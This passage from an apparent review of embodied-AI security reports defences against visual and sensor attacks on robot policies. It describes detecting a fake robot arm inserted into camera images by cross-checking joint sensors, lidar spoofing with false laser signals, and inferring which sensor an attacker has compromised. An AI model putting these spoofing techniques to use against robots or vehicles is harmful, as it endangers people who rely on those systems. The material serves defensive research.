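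The most relevant test added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the image. The check's AUROC, averaged over four sets of tasks, was 0.974 with one policy and 0.950 with another. A detector based on distances between visual features reached 0.781 and 0.713, and four other image-based methods scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Under unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds, the check's AUROC was at least 0.90 for every attack.

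After an alarm, the defence makes the policy ignore suspicious parts of the image. With the first policy, this raised the success rate under the false-arm attack from 1–7 percent to 40–70 percent, close to the rate without an attack. In a test with a real arm and a different attack, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in 16 with it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss attacks that change how the policy perceives other objects. Joint sensors measure only the arm, so they provide no information about a missing cup. To detect such an attack, the second sensor has to measure the object whose appearance the attacker changes.

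Observations must be trustworthy. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, describes attacks in which false laser signals make lidar register obstacles that don't exist. It recommends authenticating signals and checking sensor readings against each other and against maps, but warns that combining sensors also gives attackers new targets.

When two sensors disagree, the agent has to decide which one to trust. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a graph of which sensors influence which parts of the state estimate. The method infers from the pattern of alarms which sensors the attacker has probably compromised. With only a camera and a radar, a single disagreement may not be enough to tell which sensor is compromised, and the car would have to slow down until it could identify the sensor.
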